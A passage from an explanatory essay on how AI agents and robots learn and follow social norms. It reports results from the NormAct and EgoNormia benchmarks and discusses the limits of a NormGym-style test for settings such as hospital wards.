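Wynn and colleagues regard silly rules as essential to the stability of a community's norms. Such rules could help partly by showing people how reliably norms are enforced. On a well-run ward, people hardly ever break the important norms, so a new porter might work there for months without learning whether anyone would object. If the ward also requires trolleys to stand with their handles towards the window, somebody will get this wrong most days, and the porter will soon see whether colleagues speak up. This matters in Hadfield and Weingast's model, where people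 start a boycott only if they expect others to join. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Köster and colleagues in which artificial agents learned to comply with and enforce norms better when some were spurious.

The trolley rule is informative only if the people who enforce it would also enforce the serious norms, and it is worthwhile only while obeying it takes a few seconds. The same enforcement can stabilise almost any other rule, including harmful ones, and an agent with perfect normative competence would learn the harmful rules just as readily.

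Some of NormGym's norms are not silly in this sense. A queue rule is closer to a convention because it helps people coordinate, and any queue shape, even a zigzag, would work if everybody expected it. A rule that people may move only on even-numbered turns doesn't help them coordinate in this way.

### Familiar norms seen through a camera

Most robots will also have to follow norms that their software already contains in some form, such as using a crosswalk or not interrupting a conversation, but they may not detect when those norms apply. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 550 simulated scenes viewed from the agent's position. Each model received an ordinary task, such as going to a bin across the road, and could complete it with or without breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention.

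The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenes with hints. The table also shows two of the causes of failure, as percentages of all trials.

| What the model was told | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal | Failed because it didn't recognise the norm | Failed to combine the norm with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
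| Only the task | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| The rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Without a hint, the largest group of failures came from not noticing that a norm applied. For example, when the task was to mop the floor, no model ever put the mop back where it had found it. With an explicit instruction to do so, they managed it half the time. (People might also forget the mop, so not every failure would shock a human host.)

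Once the models knew the rule, more of the remaining failures came from not managing to both follow it and finish the task. In one type of scene, a lost agent has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. After receiving the rule, the models broke it less often, but the share of trials in which they both followed it and asked someone for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

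These causes are approximate because another program assigned them. A human reviewer who could see the program's answers agreed with 97 of 120. A separate comparison with one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, supports the general pattern. Its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1% when it was given a description of the relevant objects, to 70.4% when it was given the rule instead, and only to 24.5% when it was given five general norms from a large database. This suggests that the model had already learned the norms but often failed to identify which objects mattered.

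But the descriptions contained more hints than a neutral account would. Just mentioning a running tap suggests that somebody should turn it off, and the description of a friend's bedroom prompted the model to consider whether it should go in. A fairer description would also list the irrelevant objects.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real video filmed by people wearing cameras. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wearer has to balance keeping a safe distance against helping. In 1,853 multiple-choice questions, a model has to pick both the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. The best model got both right 53.7% of the time, against 92.4% for people. Without the video, it scored 22.1%, less than it would have got by always choosing the same answer. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the gap between models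 and people may well be smaller now.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks. Fewer than 25% of the errors came from misperceiving the scene, and over 70% came from poor judgement about norms. This is compatible with the NormAct results, because a model can identify a mop correctly and still fail to notice that it belongs in the cupboard. Better cameras wouldn't fix the main weakness found in either test. Ranking conflicting norms wrongly accounted for a larger share of errors in the better of the two models they examined, and a still larger share in people. EgoNormia can't show whether a model would act on a correct judgement, because the model only picks an answer.

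### From the café to the ward

NormGym's newcomers perceive almost everything correctly because the text description gives each agent's exact position. A robot on a hospital ward might not notice that it has brushed against a patient, and then it couldn't connect the nurse's annoyance with anything it had done.

Real sanctions can also arrive late, as when a nurse complains to a technician the next morning. In NormGym, a newcomer's memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps at which somebody got an X. If the X appeared 20 steps after the offence, the newcomer would no longer have a record of the move that caused it.

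Mistaken sanctions would cause even more trouble. Suppose one move in 50 breaks a norm, and people object to one breach in five but also, by mistake, to one harmless move in 100. In 5,000 moves, people would object to 20 of the 100 breaches and to 49 harmless moves. A robot that changed its conduct after every objection would be wrong about 70% of the time. It would need to wait for several objections to the same conduct, or ask what it had done wrong.

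The hidden norm never changes during an episode, which suits models that settle on a guess within the first 50 steps. If the café switched exits halfway through, such a model might keep using the old one for a long time. The test would be more useful if it also changed the norm at step 100 and counted the violations before the newcomer adapts.

Each episode also has only one norm, so a newcomer never has to learn which of two norms the community ranks higher. Every violation loses an agent the same 20 points, whether it uses the wrong door or jumps a queue. On a hospital ward, a robot that parks in the wrong place annoys someone, while one that cuts off a patient on crutches could cause a fall. A hospital could reasonably let a robot learn where to park from the staff's complaints, but it would have to program in the norm against cutting off patients before the robot's first delivery.
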